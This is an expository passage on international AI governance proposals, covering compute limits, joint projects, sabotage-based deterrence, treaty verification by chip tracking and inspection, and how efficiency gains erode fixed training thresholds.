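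The import ban would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI system helped design a car, whereas an airport can identify a Thai aircraft. The scheme leaves out military AI because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on civilian rules to come sooner.

### A limit on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop all AI training above a set number of operations. A registry would follow advanced chips from the factory to their users, and sellers would check who was buying. New chips would count their own operations and stop at the limit unless they had a licence. This resembles the tanker rules, which made shipyards build compliance into the ship. However, millions of chips already in use have no such counter.

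Fines and seizures might deter a company, but a government would not impose them on itself for a violation it had ordered. Other countries could stop selling it chips, but this would do less harm to a country that makes its own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the AI race, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, and restrict research into more efficient training.

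### Building it together

*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, lists joint research as one of seven models. The usual precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members share the cost, publish the results and do no military work. A weaker version would pool only safety research. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stronger one, in which a single multinational consortium would build advanced AI and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. As with Baruch's authority, the existence of any other large project would then be grounds for suspicion.

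Partners who share the results of a joint AI project have less reason to race one another. But a member could take the shared knowledge home and use it, as North Korea did after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the country hosting the computers could seize them.

Belfield's plan includes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would leave out China. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that even this might reassure China a little if it expected the allies to restrain the United States, but China could equally see the partnership as a larger rival.

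### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a treaty to halt AI would hold, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They propose a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, which is meant to deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. A state that tried would expect the others to sabotage its project, first covertly or through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

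The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Its value to the attacker if it succeeds must exceed

[I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, the strike must be worth 102 when π is 50 per cent, and 910 when π is 10 per cent. Secure weapons therefore make waiting the better choice. In an AI race, the paper argues, a winner that controls its AI could leave its rival unable to retaliate. If the winner loses control of the AI, the rival suffers anyway, so it gains little safety by waiting.

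Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage as the missing threat. But sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and nobody knows exactly when that will be, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, with no obvious moment to strike, and argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the theory assumes. Better defences could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain.

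In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for total dominance is self-defence rather than aggression. Their reply answers the charge that such threats are illegitimate, but not the doubts about timing.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may emerge by default. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These are not very encouraging for a contest between equals, because the attackers were either already at war with their targets or much stronger than them, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

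Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their societies and computer networks harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, because a country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to start a war to prevent it. But a state that hardens its data centres also becomes harder to restrain by sabotage, so resilience and sabotage conflict as strategies. Sabotage also requires much the same knowledge of a rival's AI projects as a treaty would.

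### How inspectors could check a rule on AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions:

- Did the declared computing work happen as its owner says?
- Do the resulting models meet the rule?
- Do the declared uses account for everything that the known data centres did?
- Is anyone hiding a data centre or a large stock of chips?

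*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that the last question is easier to answer by tracking chips than by searching for buildings. Several smaller sites can train one model together, but the chips come from only a few factories. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. Future chips might also help prove their location. A server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 km of the server, provided that nobody had copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

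Inspectors could check what the chips did by accounting for computing time, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ten thousand H100 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 96 per cent of the declared work, the remaining 288,000 hours are enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations, far below a limit of 10²⁵. But if the same gap recurred every month, after about two years the unconfirmed hours would add up to enough to hide a forbidden run.

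Inspectors could check a declaration of computing work by rerunning random parts of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. If 5 per cent of the parts are false, rerunning 50 random parts gives a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false part. The inspectors would need to report only whether the results matched, which would keep the model itself secret. Devices on the cables between chips, or sensors that measure power use, could show whether the declaration left out any work.

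Insiders can also reveal violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, and an informant exposed Taiwan's nuclear one. If 500 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only 20 people know. A secret project on the scale of a frontier lab would need many engineers, but a government can choose loyal ones and threaten them, so the true chances could be much lower. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers.

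### What is ready, and what is not

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Usable now, if governments grant access |
| Interviews, whistleblowers, national intelligence | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Cloud companies' records, electricity use | Usable now where operators cooperate |
| Repeating declared work | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust |
| Devices added to existing chips | One version could take under two years to design and test |
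| Operation counters inside new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |

Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers: security features in chips, devices on network cables, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. For now, only the last three, which depend on people, are close to ready. They expect that cheaters could still evade the first three until research has advanced substantially.

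Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software has recognised AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but in data centres whose operators had no reason to hide it. Progress has been slow. The two-year estimate for added devices dates from Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 report, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed this kind of metering among ideas without working prototypes. He argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal.

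Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even without the new technology, because physical access can often replace it. They are probably right, but relying on physical access worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. A sealed device might reveal only that a training run was legal, while a human inspector in the same building could learn how the company trains its models.

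Even perfect verification would show only that a state had obeyed the rule. Tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable, so an unsafe model could pass all of them.

### Hard to classify, easier to count

AI belongs in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and hard to classify as civilian or military. For example, a shop and an army can use the same model to plan deliveries. States have had the least success in controlling technologies of this kind.

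Verification has better prospects with chips, because a few companies design the most advanced ones, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits. Chips also have both military and civilian uses, and counting them does not reveal what they are being used for. But a limit on all large training runs would not require inspectors to tell military runs from civilian ones, just as Baruch's plan did not require them to distinguish military from civilian enrichment plants. This answers the part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection about telling military and civilian uses apart. Their concern that inspections reveal too much remains until there are working devices that can check compliance without exposing confidential information.

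A limit on training also does little about weapons that use existing or smaller models. To address these, Vaynman and Volpe suggested in the 2025 collection that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Its members would give military systems distinct hardware or digital marks so others could recognise them. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. A state that wanted to hide a military system would still have a strong reason to leave the mark off, so the cartel would work best for systems that states do not mind showing.

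The advantage of counting chips may not last. China is building its own chip industry, and Ansari thinks the few firms that control production may lose that control around the time the necessary hardware is ready.

### How fast a fixed limit loses its effect

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a system now takes 10,000 chips a month to train, three more years at those rates would have this effect:

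| Compute halves every | Chips needed after three years, for one month |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 68 |
| 8 months | 440 |
| 14 months | 1,700 |

The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. On the middle estimate, a treaty meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would within three years require monitoring much smaller sites, which are more numerous and easier to hide. The estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use other software. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques and found that most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

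Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit on training compute whenever a smaller training run matches an earlier model's test results. Regulators who want to cover only the leading models need to raise their threshold instead, because those models keep growing. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations. A treaty would therefore have to settle whether its limit was meant to restrict models above a given level of capability or to cover only the leading models.

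A limit on training size could slow AI progress even if more efficient methods eventually undo its effect. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. Combined with the middle estimate for efficiency gains, this is equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute each year. If training size were frozen, efficiency gains alone would be equivalent to slightly less than a threefold increase each year, so a 1,000-fold improvement would take about six and a half years instead of just under three. These rates might not continue. A freeze could slow the discovery of efficient methods by preventing large experiments, while AI systems that do research could speed it up.

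### Time to negotiate, time to build

Twenty-five years passed between the first atomic bomb and the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and another 27 before the Additional Protocol gave inspectors a better chance of finding secret plants. The tanker rules of 1973 took effect in 1983. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, was first proposed at a 1985 summit. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and do not expect to start research until 2034.

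Governments have sometimes moved faster. The Washington naval conference took three months, and Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty within weeks of an American threat. Trager and colleagues think states could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, perhaps starting with a small group. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near disaster could push rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

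A crisis could shorten the negotiations but would do less to speed up the engineering. If chipmakers began full development of built-in counters in January 2027, Ansari's figures imply the new chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. An agreement before then would have to rely mostly on inspectors, interviews and intelligence, and each chip sold in the meantime would add to the number inspectors had to find and count.
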